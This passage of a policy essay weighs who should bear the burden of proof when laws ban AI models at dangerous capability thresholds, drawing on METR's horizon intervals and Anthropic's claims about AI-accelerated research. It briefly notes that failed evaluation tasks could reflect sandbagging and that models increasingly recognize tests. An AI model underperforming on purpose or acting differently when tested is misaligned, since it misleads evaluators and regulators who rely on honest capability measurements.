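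If the law had banned models at the Critical level and required the government to prove that a model had reached it, Astra would probably have stayed legal until September. Requiring OpenAI to prove that Astra was below that level would have made the model illegal in August. That precaution would have been right in this case, and the ban would have taken effect 25 days earlier. OpenAI's own policy is to restrict such models instead of banning them, and it began releasing Astra two days after the finding, with limits on its cybersecurity functions.

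The burden of proof can have a much larger effect on a measured limit. Under the first scoring rule, Sol's interval runs from 0.44 times the estimate to 3.5 times the estimate. If another model's interval had the same proportions, the 24-hour limit would work like this:

| Requirement | Part of the interval that decides | Estimated horizon at which the ban begins |
|---|---|---|
| Government must be nearly certain | Lower end above 24 hours | About 54 hours |
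| Government must show it is more likely than not | Estimate above 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Developer must rule it out | Upper end above 24 hours | About 7 hours |

The strictest and most lenient versions differ by a factor of eight, or three doublings. If horizons double roughly every four months, as Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (2026), putting the burden on the developer would make the ban apply about a year earlier. (The true difference is probably smaller, since METR has more tasks at the shorter lengths and its intervals there should be narrower.)

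A year is a substantial gain if the danger is irreversible. But a law meant for models with a horizon of 24 hours would also ban models with a horizon of seven hours, along with every translation service and supervised invoice tool that runs on them. The developer would also find it very hard to show that a model falls outside the ban, because its evidence would be mostly failed tasks, which a sceptical regulator could always attribute to poor elicitation or sandbagging. That objection will become stronger as models get better at recognizing tests.

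A recent dispute over Anthropic's research raises the same question with a different measure. Anthropic has promised stronger security by the time its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one, and said in August that it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the claim and estimated that the pace had doubled, the figure Schlangen cites in his objections to the superintelligence bill. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times the pace of a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the underlying statistical estimate, 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a narrower interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Both ranges extend above and below 2, so these estimates alone can't prove either side right.

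METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning for that figure from the public version, including the evidence that METR found most convincing. A developer that bears the burden of proof has a reason to disclose any such evidence that helps its case. If the government bears the burden, the law must give prosecutors the power to obtain the evidence and allow the defendant to challenge it.

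Using both rules for different purposes would make sense. When a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability, a regulator could limit access to the model and order more tests, which would do relatively little harm if the suspicion proved wrong. Prison or a permanent ban should require a finding that the model has the capability. The temporary restriction would need a deadline or a regular review, because more tests that don't find the capability might never be enough to lift it.
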